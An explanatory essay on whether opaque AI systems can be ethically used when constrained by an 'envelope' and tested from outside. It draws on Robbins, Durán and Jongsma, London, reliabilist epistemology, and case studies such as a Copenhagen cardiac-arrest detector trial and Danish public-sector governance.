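# Whether opaque AI can be ethically acceptable when it is constrained and tested from outside

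## What opacity is, and the argument for accepting it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is *opaque* if people, including those who built it, cannot follow its *internals*, meaning its parameters and computations, well enough to say why it gave a particular output. Such a system is also called a *black box*, because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. Many medical image classifiers, many credit models and all large language models are opaque to some degree. Philosophers disagree about whether using them is ethically acceptable. Some think that a *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts a system to use and answers for that use, may rely on an opaque system after limiting what it can take in and do, and after testing from outside how well it performs. Others reply that the tests prove less than their users claim, or that the deployer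 still owes something to the people affected.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, compares two opaque systems. One labels a photograph of a mole malignant or not malignant, and the other determines whether an applicant gets a loan. Nobody can say why either gave the output it did. Robbins accepts the mole classifier as long as it is more effective than dermatologists, and adds that it works well because it does not depend on reasons a human could articulate. But Robbins holds that someone refused a loan has been harmed, though not physically, and deserves an explanation of how the decision was made. The most obvious explanation for treating the systems differently, that opacity matters more when more is at stake, does not fit these cases well, because a missed melanoma can kill and a refused loan rarely does.

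British opinion leans the same way. The UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found the public particularly positive about AI that detects cancer and averse to AI that assesses the risk that a person won't repay a loan. The gap is narrower in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents. From a list of possible concerns, 41% picked transparency in decision making for cancer scans and 54% picked it for loans, but on balance respondents saw more benefit than cause for concern in both uses. When asked about automated decisions in general, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. Yet *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two five-day citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, that put accuracy ahead of explanation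 in healthcare scenarios and gave explanation equal or greater weight in other scenarios. Answers to the general survey question seem to average over uses that people judge quite differently when asked about each one.

### How a trained network becomes opaque

A modern mole classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, the next layer does the same with the sums, and so on until the last layer produces a score for "malignant". At the start of training the parameters are random, so the scores are worthless. The developers feed in a picture that doctors have already diagnosed, compare the score with the diagnosis, and run a procedure that nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced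 the error. They repeat this with many thousands of pictures. Afterwards they test the network on other pictures with known diagnoses that were not used in training.

No one chooses the value of any parameter, and usually no single parameter stands for an irregular border or a change of colour. The developers know the architecture, the training procedure and the data. They can print out every parameter and redo any multiplication by hand, but they cannot get from millions of such numbers to a sentence of the form "this mole scored as malignant because...". So a system can be opaque to people who have complete access to it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, illustrate this by imagining an algorithm halted in mid-run. A human could not account for its current state or earlier ones, or predict those to come.

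The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible, as human slowness does for most computer simulations. What counts as relevant can also vary between people. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in this tradition attribute opacity to agents' limits, although some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from those limits.

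Whether a process counts as opaque on this definition depends on what is "relevant". *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) favours a revision by Durán and Formanek, on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey every step of the *justification*. If the justification for believing the mole classifier consists of its test results, a dermatologist could survey all of it, and the network's internals would be irrelevant. But nobody can survey the justification if it includes the steps inside the network. Defenders and critics of opaque AI disagree about which kind of justification is needed, so a definition will not settle their dispute.

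### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

Systems can also be opaque for more ordinary reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) divides opacity into three kinds by its cause. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand the workings even when they can see them. Finally, machine learning, at the scale where it works well, may produce something too complex for anyone to follow. The philosophy blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that this last kind is a variant of the opacity Humphreys defined.

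A system can be opaque because it is secret, even if it is simple enough to understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood that someone will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, describes a worse case of secrecy. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay, and a press investigation found that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The company could have disclosed the appeal and success rates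 without revealing any code. It fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026.

If a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, the owner can disclose how it works, or a court can order disclosure. An expert can interpret a system for people who lack the training to understand it. In both cases somebody understands the system, or could. The question of whether it is acceptable to use a system that *nobody* understands is therefore about opacity that comes from complexity. The loan case raises this question only if the bank itself cannot find out the grounds for the decision. If the bank could look them up but tells the customer only that "the system has decided", Müller calls the opacity shallow, and the customer can complain about it without a theory of neural networks.

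### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

People who demand transparency conflate several things. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a loan scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. A *post hoc explanation* comes afterwards, from a second method that approximates the opaque model but leaves it as opaque as before. It might be a heatmap over the photograph of the mole, or a short decision tree that gives mostly the same labels as the network.

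Durán and Jongsma doubt that such explanations, which they confusingly call "transparency", supply knowledge. Suppose the second method yields a rule that relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to its label. They argue that a doctor has no reason to think the rule describes what went on in the network. For all the doctor knows, the explaining algorithm ignores variables that matter and is as opaque as the network, so the doctor would still be relying on an opaque algorithm. The claim about opacity seems overstated, since anybody can follow a decision tree with six branches. But even if we checked that the tree and the network agree on a great many moles, that would not establish that they reached their labels in the same way.

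A deployer can disclose what a system is for, what data it was trained on, how its errors fall across groups and who tested it, without an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation. Cofone argues that "it's too complex" is no answer when someone asks how many people a system approved or refused. Robbins wants this kind of information before anyone uses a system. For instance, developers trained skin cancer classifiers mostly on pictures of fair skin, and the classifiers do poorly on darker skin. A clinic can find that out and restrict its use of the classifier accordingly, even though the network remains a black box.

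### Believing an output and acting on it

Müller observes that someone who asks "why?" after being refused credit wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just an account of what caused it. Two kinds of justification are easy to confuse here. *Epistemic justification* means good grounds for believing that an output is correct, while *normative justification* means good moral grounds for acting on the output or for using the system in the first place.

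Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians need good grounds for believing a prediction before they act on it, but that these grounds are not enough. Their example is an algorithm that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in preterm babies. Suppose the algorithm is reliable and shows a raised risk. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, which exposes some babies to drugs they do not need. Because antibiotics have side effects, others would wait for the first symptoms, which means treating some infections late. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, but they cannot tell from the prediction which harm is worse.

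This distinction helps separate the mole case from the loan case. A label on a mole is a claim about tissue that a biopsy can check. The patient and the clinic both want it to be right, and the patient has a say in the separate decision about treatment that follows. The loan system's output is already a decision. Even if the forecast behind it is sound, and one in five applicants like this one default, the lender still has to justify refusing *this* applicant at that level of risk, and here their interests diverge. The applicant could also use a reason, for example to correct a mistake in the file or pay off a debt before applying again, while a patient has much less use for the reason behind a label. This is consistent with the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, where the most common worry about loan tools was about accounting for individual differences, at 59%, slightly ahead of transparency.

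None of this depends on whether a system is used in medicine or finance. nH Predict made a medical forecast, but once managers required their staff to follow it, it functioned much like a loan refusal. A credit score that only picks out files for a loan officer to read more carefully is closer to the mole example.

### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out the whole case for using opaque AI. What follows is a reconstruction that draws on several of them.

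1. The deployer has limited the system's inputs, task and outputs, so that people know its worst result and can tolerate it.
2. Outside tests show that the system works well enough in the conditions of use.
3. No available alternative is better overall.
4. The deployer owes nobody anything that only knowledge of the internals could supply.
5. The deployer has shown all this to the standard that the stakes demand.

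Therefore the deployer may use the system, though nobody understands its internals.

The conclusion is that opaque AI may be used, not that it must be, and it depends on the task itself being ethically acceptable. Robbins concedes that knowing all the limits of a machine whose task is to kill someone would not make the machine acceptable. Few of the writers cited here would accept all five premises. Durán and Jongsma expressly decline to infer from an algorithm's reliability that its use is justified in every case, and Robbins accepts opaque AI for assessing moles but rejects it for deciding on loans.

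The premise about limits (1) comes from Robbins. He borrows from robotics the idea of an *envelope*, the bounds within which a system may work. The worst result for the mole classifier is that it labels a malignant mole harmless. Whether anyone should tolerate that result depends on how often dermatologists make the same mistake, so this premise depends on the comparison with alternatives (3). Robbins makes only half of the comparison the argument needs. He requires the classifier to be more effective than dermatologists, but he does not ask whether an interpretable model could do the same job. Critics object most strongly to this omission. One of them, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would exclude black boxes altogether from sensitive practices such as medicine.

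Durán and Jongsma supply premise (2), about testing. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a system's reliability justifies belief in its output whether or not anyone understands the system. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* defends much the same view of instruments, simulations and machine learning, adding that reliability holds under a specified range of conditions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue instead, mainly from military examples, that the judgement and character of the people who use opaque systems can mitigate many of the worries about them. If they are right, the "conditions of use" that a test has to reproduce include the users' skill, which is harder to keep constant than the lighting in a photograph.

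These authors disagree most about premise (4), which concerns what the deployer owes. For medicine, Durán and Jongsma largely accept it. Physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Patients need to hear about treatment options, risks and side effects and weigh them by their own values, and a doctor can discuss these with them without explaining the algorithm. For loans, Robbins denies the premise, which is in tension with his general thesis that opaque algorithms are acceptable when they have an envelope. A loan system can have as tight an envelope as a mole classifier, since it takes in an application form and outputs yes or no. If the system is unacceptable even with that envelope, the reason must be something that the lender owes the applicant, so the argument needs a separate premise for it.

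The last premise (5) concerns evidence, and it can be false even if all the others are true. For example, a clinic might happen to own an excellent classifier that nobody has tested. Robbins holds that using a mole classifier without knowing its success rate is as unethical as using a bad one. Cofone recommends that buyers ask for error rates and validation results during procurement, and treat a vendor's lack of performance data as a warning sign. Neither says how much evidence a given level of risk requires.

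## Limiting what the system takes in and what it can do

Premise (1) relies on the idea of an envelope, which Robbins borrowed from robotics. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines a robot's work envelope as the volume that all its possible programmed movements would sweep through. Factories mark that area on the floor and keep people out while the robot is working, so the robot doesn't have to recognise people or work out how to avoid them. This protects people only while they stay outside. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen during programming, repair or adjustment, when a worker may have to be inside the envelope.

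Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the idea from factories to everyday life. A dishwasher is a robot that people buy together with its envelope, a closed box built around the few things the machine can do. Robbins compares it with a humanoid robot standing at a sink. The humanoid would keep encountering objects nobody had planned for, and might scour a nonstick pan or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Its task would also be vague, since "wash the dishes" could include collecting them from around the house or sweeping up a broken glass. Floridi thought drones and driverless vehicles were getting better for much the same reason that dishwashers work. People had made the surroundings easier for limited machines to handle, and the machines themselves had not become intelligent.

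Floridi's claim is about when machines succeed, and Robbins turns it into a claim about when they are *acceptable*. This needs a further argument, because a machine can do its job well and still harm bystanders. Robbins argues that an envelope lets people work out in advance what a machine might do to them, even if they can't work out why.

### Five things to know, and one rule

Robbins thinks people need to know a system's training data, boundaries, inputs, function and outputs before they can define its envelope.

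Two systems with identical code can behave very differently if they are trained on different examples. A face recognition system trained only on pictures of old white men will do badly on young black women, so a buyer should at least know how many faces the developers used and how they break down by age, sex and ethnicity. Sometimes what people learn about the data should lead them to reject a system instead of limiting it. If the data behind a predictive policing system is biased against African Americans, Robbins argues that the developers should fix the data if they can and that the police should not use the system as it is.

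A system's boundaries are the situations it will meet, and an input is the combined data it takes from one of them. A robot vacuum cleaner's boundary is one floor of a home, which the owner can check for hazards beforehand. Nobody could do the same for a robot that guides blind people outdoors. A mole classifier takes in a single picture, while a driverless car's many sensors produce endless combinations of data.

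A system's function is what it is for, and its outputs are all the things it can do in carrying out that function. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, and its outputs include every turn, swerve and use of the brakes. People who know only a system's function can be badly surprised by its outputs. Robbins imagines a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, with the function of stopping its opponent from winning, which it does by messing up the board. The real AlphaGo can't do this because it can only output legal moves.

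AlphaGo also illustrates Robbins's conclusion that if people cannot foresee a system's inputs, its outputs must be harmless whatever the input. Someone could feed AlphaGo live video from security cameras around the world, and it would still produce only Go moves. Robbins contrasts this with a hospital robot that looks at arriving patients, talks to them and decides their place in the queue. Patients can arrive with any condition and any story, and a patient whom the robot places too far back may die.

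The triage robot fails this test because hospital staff act on its output, whereas a move in Go affects nobody. The output itself could be a single number, which is no more complicated than a Go move. Establishing that a system is harmless therefore requires knowing what people will do with each possible output, as well as what the outputs are. The mole classifier has only two outputs, but one of them can contribute to a death. Under Robbins's rule, a clinic therefore has to restrict the inputs, for example to clear photographs of moles on the skin types that the training data covered.

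Robbins accepts that a triage robot might do less harm than human staff, but he objects that it would be nearly impossible to show this by testing, especially before the robot is in use. The rule therefore depends partly on how well such systems can be tested. If someone found a way to test a system with open-ended inputs well enough, the rule would lose much of its support, and a comparison of harms would have to replace it.

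### The cardiac-arrest detector

Robbins's most detailed example is a program that processes the sound of emergency calls and outputs "true" if the voice pattern is associated with cardiac arrest and "false" otherwise. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a detector of this kind, trained on recorded calls to Copenhagen's emergency line. A neural network turns the speech into text, and a classifier predicts from the text whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher gets no explanation of the prediction.

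A detector that monitors emergency calls for cardiac arrest has four possible outcomes. A correct alarm may help save a life. A false alarm may send out an ambulance for nothing, and people can decide beforehand whether they accept that risk. If there is no cardiac arrest and no alarm, the call goes on as it would have anyway. The worst outcome is a cardiac arrest that the detector misses. Robbins argues that even then the consequences are the same as if the emergency service had no detector, and he judges the machine acceptable.

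The program has only two outputs, but callers can say anything, in any accent and over any background noise. By Robbins's own rule, the outputs must be harmless enough to make up for such unrestricted inputs, so much depends on the argument that missed cases do no harm. A missed case is harmless only if the dispatcher listens as carefully as before. If dispatchers start to rely on the detector and take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the problem is probably something else, they will miss some arrests they would have recognised unaided, leaving those callers worse off than if there were no detector. None of the five things on Robbins's list would reveal this, because it depends on the dispatchers' habits.

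Robbins was writing before anyone had published a randomised trial of such a detector. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported one that ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest for every second of a call and flagged the call as a suspected arrest if the probability passed a set threshold. A random number generator then determined whether the system showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

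The service received 226,130 calls, but the model processed only 169,049 of them because the servers couldn't handle the load. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of those. After removing false alarms, repeat calls, calls where someone had already started resuscitation and a few other kinds, they had 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
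|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of confirmed arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, the alert came on average 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

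Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the model's alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more. The dispatchers may also have had a decent reason not to comply. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, which means between four and five false alarms for each real cardiac arrest. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

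These results change the assessment of two of Robbins's outcomes. A correct alarm helped much less than the model's accuracy would suggest, because a person had to act on it. Most alarms were false, and acting on every false alarm would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That increase is modest, but the burden falls partly on people other than the caller, such as the next person who needs an ambulance, and Robbins's assessment leaves them out.

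The trial provides almost no evidence about the worst outcome, because the researchers randomised only calls that the model had flagged. The model failed to flag about 15% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, or roughly 165 calls, and those are the calls where relying on it would do harm. The design also gave dispatchers little reason to rely on it. Half of the randomised alerts never appeared on screen, the servers were down for a quarter of calls, and dispatchers did not know whether the model was running unless an alert appeared. In routine use, the lack of an alert would be much more reassuring. Dispatchers could then relax when they see no alert, even if they ignore the alerts they do get and so don't seem to rely on the model much. An emergency service could test for this by randomising whole shifts to work with or without the model, and then comparing how many unflagged arrests the dispatchers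 recognised.

### Systems that nobody can envelop

Some systems have no workable envelope, and Robbins thinks using them is unethical. Either people know too little about such a system to draw an envelope, and so cannot prevent the harm, or they know that it will cause harm where it operates but find the envelope too expensive or impractical to build.

Digital assistants are his example of too little knowledge. In 2018 an Amazon Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard background talk as a series of commands, but this did not help other owners prevent the same thing. Driverless cars are his example of an impractical envelope. To build one, a country would have to keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road, fit signs and lane markings with transmitters, and stop the cars from leaving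 the zone. He accepts that his standard would remove the "autopilot" option from Tesla's cars. He also addresses Elon Musk's argument that opponents of autonomous cars are killing people by delaying a technology that will save lives, but answers only that envelopment leaves plenty of room for other kinds of AI.

This verdict seems too quick. Robbins wrote after two fatal crashes in 2018, when there was little other evidence. Driverless taxis now carry passengers among pedestrians and cyclists, and his dilemma does not account for their safety record. If a car without a full envelope injured far fewer people than human drivers do, banning it because it lacks one would lead to more deaths. Robbins treats premise (1) here as a condition that a system must meet before anyone considers the alternatives in (3), though his own case for the mole classifier rests on a comparison with dermatologists.

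It is also unclear what counts as the "system". A driverless car contains many smaller programs, and one that counts the people in the car from a picture of the interior has a good envelope. Robbins replies that passengers experience the whole car turning and braking, so people must judge the car as a whole. The carmaker, as the user of the parts, should also know the limits of each part. This seems right, and it means that combining acceptable components isn't enough to make an acceptable system.

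Robbins acknowledges that an envelope does not make a bad purpose good or a system effective. An enveloped machine can still be "spectacularly bad" at its job, though a precise function at least gives testers something to measure. An envelope also does not address wider effects on society. Robbins thinks some countries would be better off if the choice to use a gun did not exist, even though people understand very well how guns work.

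The envelope may also be unjust. If governments rebuilt the roads for driverless cars, people who could not afford one would be left with crumbling roads for ordinary cars. If machines relied on sensors implanted in people's bodies, they would not detect anyone who refused an implant for the sake of privacy. Floridi had already warned that people might end up adapting to their machines because the machines would not work otherwise. Fencing off a city's streets would shut out everyone who used to walk there, many more people than a fence around a factory robot inconveniences. Robbins therefore wants people to know what the envelope would be before the machine arrives, while they can still decide that the machine isn't worth it.

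### Governance as a constraint

Besides physical and technical limits, an organisation can constrain a system through rules about who checks its outputs, who may change it and who can switch it off. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority does this. The authority keeps a register of about 809,000 companies and checks their filings for mistakes and fraud. The researchers interviewed its data scientists and several case workers between 2018 and 2020, and studied eight machine learning projects.

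One project used a neural network to check whether a new company's founding document was signed. An outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document. The developers had trained it only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its response to anything else was unpredictable. They presumably knew their training data and intended inputs, so they already had much of the knowledge that Robbins asks for. But nothing blocked other inputs until the outside test revealed the problem and the developers added a filter to reject pictures of other things. Premise (1) therefore depends on premise (2) in practice, because people often discover by testing that a limit they believed in does not exist.

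The authority also split large problems into small, loosely connected models so that a failure in one would stay local. It avoided models that go on learning from incoming data, and instead retrained its models in controlled steps with the help of case workers. Controlled retraining matters for any envelope, because what people have learned about one version of a model may not hold for the next. For some models, case workers could raise or lower the threshold at which the model flagged a case. They could also "mute" a model, and did so with one whose output was useless to them. A case worker verified every decision that a customer-facing model suggested.

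For signatures, this last check works very well. The case worker looks at the page, sees that nobody has signed it, and can give the company that reason without mentioning the neural network. But the authority also had a model that estimated how likely a newly registered company was to be a vehicle for fraud. The case worker can't confirm that by glancing at a document, so they have to investigate, and they may find it hard to set the model's score aside. One team leader told the researchers that, because a human is always involved, the authority legally needs to present only that human's decision in court. He said staff wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution as well. Still, the legal position would apparently be the same if the case worker had simply approved whatever the model suggested.

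Human checks on a system's output can become a formality. The Danish Tax Agency runs a digital risk assessment on companies that apply for tax registration, then must decide whether to refuse a risky company or demand financial security. Denmark's national audit office found that in several cases the agency had not justified its approval of high-risk companies (Rigsrevisionen, 2025). The weak point was the human decision that followed the risk assessment, which may not itself be opaque.

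Asatiani and colleagues conclude that envelopment lets an organisation use more accurate, less explainable models without excessive risk, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They chose to study an authority that had unusual technical skill and a commitment to explainability, and that paid half the cost of one researcher's doctorate. They relied mostly on what its staff told them, and could not examine long-term effects. The study describes in useful detail how a capable public body builds an envelope, but it does not measure whether errors or harm went down. The researchers also saw no discussion of limits on what the models were for, probably because the law had already fixed each project's purpose. A private company often has more freedom to find new uses for a model it already owns.

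### Whether oversight can stand in for a limit on outputs

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, give institutions a much larger role. Their proposal, LoBOX (short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"), has three stages. Developers and deployers first reduce avoidable opacity, such as that caused by poor documentation or secrecy. They then bound what remains by setting conditions for the model's use and monitoring the model with post hoc explanations. Where understanding still falls short, people have to trust institutions, which earn that trust through audits, appeals and the power to intervene. Findings at this point can send a system back to an earlier stage.

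They illustrate this with invented scenarios. In one, a health agency uses an opaque model to rank patients waiting for specialist treatment. The agency restricts it to non-emergency referrals and requires people to review unusual predictions. The model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease, because younger patients with similar test results had often recovered without treatment. The physician notices that the ranking looks wrong and refers the patient anyway. The restriction to non-emergency cases is an envelope in Robbins's sense, and it makes this system much safer than his triage robot. But the review works because the error is obvious, and a wrong ranking that looked plausible would have gone through.

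In another scenario, a group of banks uses an opaque model to decide on loans. Post hoc explanations are inconsistent between similar applicants, and the model disproportionately harms marginalised groups. The regulator requires the banks to publish differences in approval rates, submit to audits, answer to an ombudsperson who hears applicants' complaints, and stop updating the model without recertification. These requirements are meant to make wrongful refusals visible and correctable. They don't limit the model's outputs, since it can still refuse anyone.

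Whether that is good enough depends on when the oversight happens. A case worker who checks for a signature before the authority rejects a document can stop a wrong output from taking effect. As long as the case worker really looks, the worst the model can do is waste a minute. Such a check limits what the system can do, even though a person carries it out. Audits, ombudspersons and ethics boards mostly come in after the output has taken effect. They can lead the deployer to tighten the limits for the next person, but they don't reduce the worst result for the person already affected, unless someone can undo it.

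A loan refusal can often be reversed. If an ombudsperson could overturn a wrongful refusal within a week, the applicant would get most of the protection that a limit on outputs would have provided. This works only if people know they can complain and do so. According to the lawsuit over nH Predict, most appeals succeeded but hardly any patients appealed, so the right of appeal can't have restrained the insurer much. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and not yet fully operational, and that trust in institutions is low in many places with weak enforcement. They treat this mainly as a matter of adapting the framework to different cultures, but effective enforcement seems to be a condition for using it, because a deployer in a country with no functioning regulator cannot pass the third stage.

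A missed cardiac arrest is different because no board can reverse it. The service might discover in a review months later that dispatchers had begun to miss more arrests on calls without an alert, and could then retrain them or switch the detector off. That would help later callers but would not make the detector's worst result tolerable for those who had already died. For a system like this, premise (1) therefore needs a safeguard that works during the call, such as dispatchers going through their own questions whether or not an alert appears.

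## Reliability in place of explanation

Premise (2) holds that outside tests show that a system works well enough in the conditions of use. Even if we assume for now that the tests are good, it is not obvious that a record of right answers gives anyone good grounds for believing the next answer when nobody can say how the system arrived at it. The best-known argument that such a record does give good grounds comes from medicine.

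### London's argument from medicine

Doctors who consult a specialist can ask whether the specialist considered some symptom, and they expect an answer based on medical principles. Critics of opaque AI expect the same of a machine. In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London traces this expectation back to Aristotle, who distinguished experience from theory. Someone with only experience knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy, while someone with only theory knows that eating lean meat does. A master of medicine knows both, and can explain that chicken is healthy because it is lean. Aristotle thought it best to have both experience and theory, but also that people with only experience often get better results than people with only theory.

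Structural engineers come close to Aristotle's ideal. They know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and can justify each decision in those terms. London argues that medicine differs because doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

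Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Another false theory led doctors to give patients with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In a trial of high-dose vitamin supplements for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers usually had a theory of why they would work.

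London concludes that where causal knowledge is limited, careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some offsetting benefit. He also argues that regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, so his argument needs premise (1) as well as premise (2).

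His examples support two different claims. Radical mastectomy shows that an explanation can't replace a test, but not that an explanation is useless to someone who already has the test results. Aspirin and lithium support premise (2) better, since doctors had good grounds for prescribing them without knowing how they act on the body. But doctors did know what was in the tablets, and every tablet was the same. With a mole classifier, nobody knows how the instrument itself gets from picture to label, and a small difference between two pictures can change the label unexpectedly. Its past successes are therefore informative about the next picture only if that picture resembles the earlier ones in the respects that affect the network's output. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem because, as London points out, patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials. But a doctor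 can make an educated guess about how a drug will affect someone with weak kidneys, and has much less basis for predicting how the classifier will label a photograph unlike the test photographs.

Maya Krishnan makes a more general case in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretable" and similar words lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether a technique makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or the absence of discrimination, and that there may be other means. For example, someone who worries that a classifier discriminates could compare its error rates across groups. The first argument seems too strong, since a short loan scorecard is interpretable in a clear sense. The second argument doesn't depend on the first, but Krishnan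 still needs another source of justified belief, and the obvious candidate is reliability.

### Reliabilism and the clairvoyant

Philosophers have debated for decades whether reliability can justify belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the main version of the view that it can, process reliabilism, to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. He didn't specify what proportion of the beliefs must be true, though it has to be well above half. On this view, people don't need to understand the process. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even without a theory of vision. If Goldman is right, ignorance of a network's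 internals does not in itself make it unjustified to believe the network's output.

Laurence BonJour's standard objection, from 1980, describes a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified in believing this, even though the process that produced the belief is reliable. A dermatologist who simply believed the labels of an excellent but untested classifier would be in much the same position.

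Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and call a belief justified if its source is on the good list or resembles something on it. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list. Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a reliable mental system, such as vision, that developed through learning and innate constraints. That excludes Norman if he got his power from, say, a neurosurgeon's prank. Lyons's condition doesn't help much with classifiers, which aren't part of anybody's mind. Goldman's lists fit them better, since people can put a classifier on the good list because of its record.

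Premise (2) is more demanding than Goldman's original theory because it requires tests to *show* that the system is reliable, which gives the deployer evidence that Norman lacks. Someone who shares BonJour's view of Norman could still accept a tested classifier, just as they would start to believe Norman if researchers had confirmed a thousand of his claims. So the objection weakens reliabilism as a theory of justification more than it weakens the argument for opaque AI. But it does support Robbins's view that nobody should rely on an untested classifier, however good it is.

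The checks also have to be independent of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again, and she eventually infers that the gauge is reliable. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it scored a classifier against diagnoses doctors made after seeing its labels. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies this lesson to astronomy, where opaque machine learning can help reconstruct images from sparse, noisy data. It recommends trusting such methods only where other methods can independently check the results, and argues that explainable methods are then hardly needed. Biopsies provide such a check on mole classifiers. Lenders often lack one, because a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant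 would have repaid.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma adapt reliabilism to algorithms. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a given dose because the program is reliable. They borrow a formal statement of the view, on which a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than if the earlier results had come from an unreliable process by luck. This is a weak standard, because results can meet it without being very likely to be trustworthy.

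The argument therefore depends mostly on reliability indicators, Durán and Jongsma's term for the evidence from which people judge that an algorithm is reliable. The original account has four. The first is verification and validation, which compares the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is just an artefact of how someone built the model. The others are the past successes and failures of the methods used, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert judgement, because medicine depends heavily on it and because the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement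 of local doctors.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts the indicators into three types. The technical type includes accuracy, data handling and validation. The scientific type is how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts and theories of its field. The social type consists of debate, replication and testing by the wider community. Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient. His main example is a network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal".

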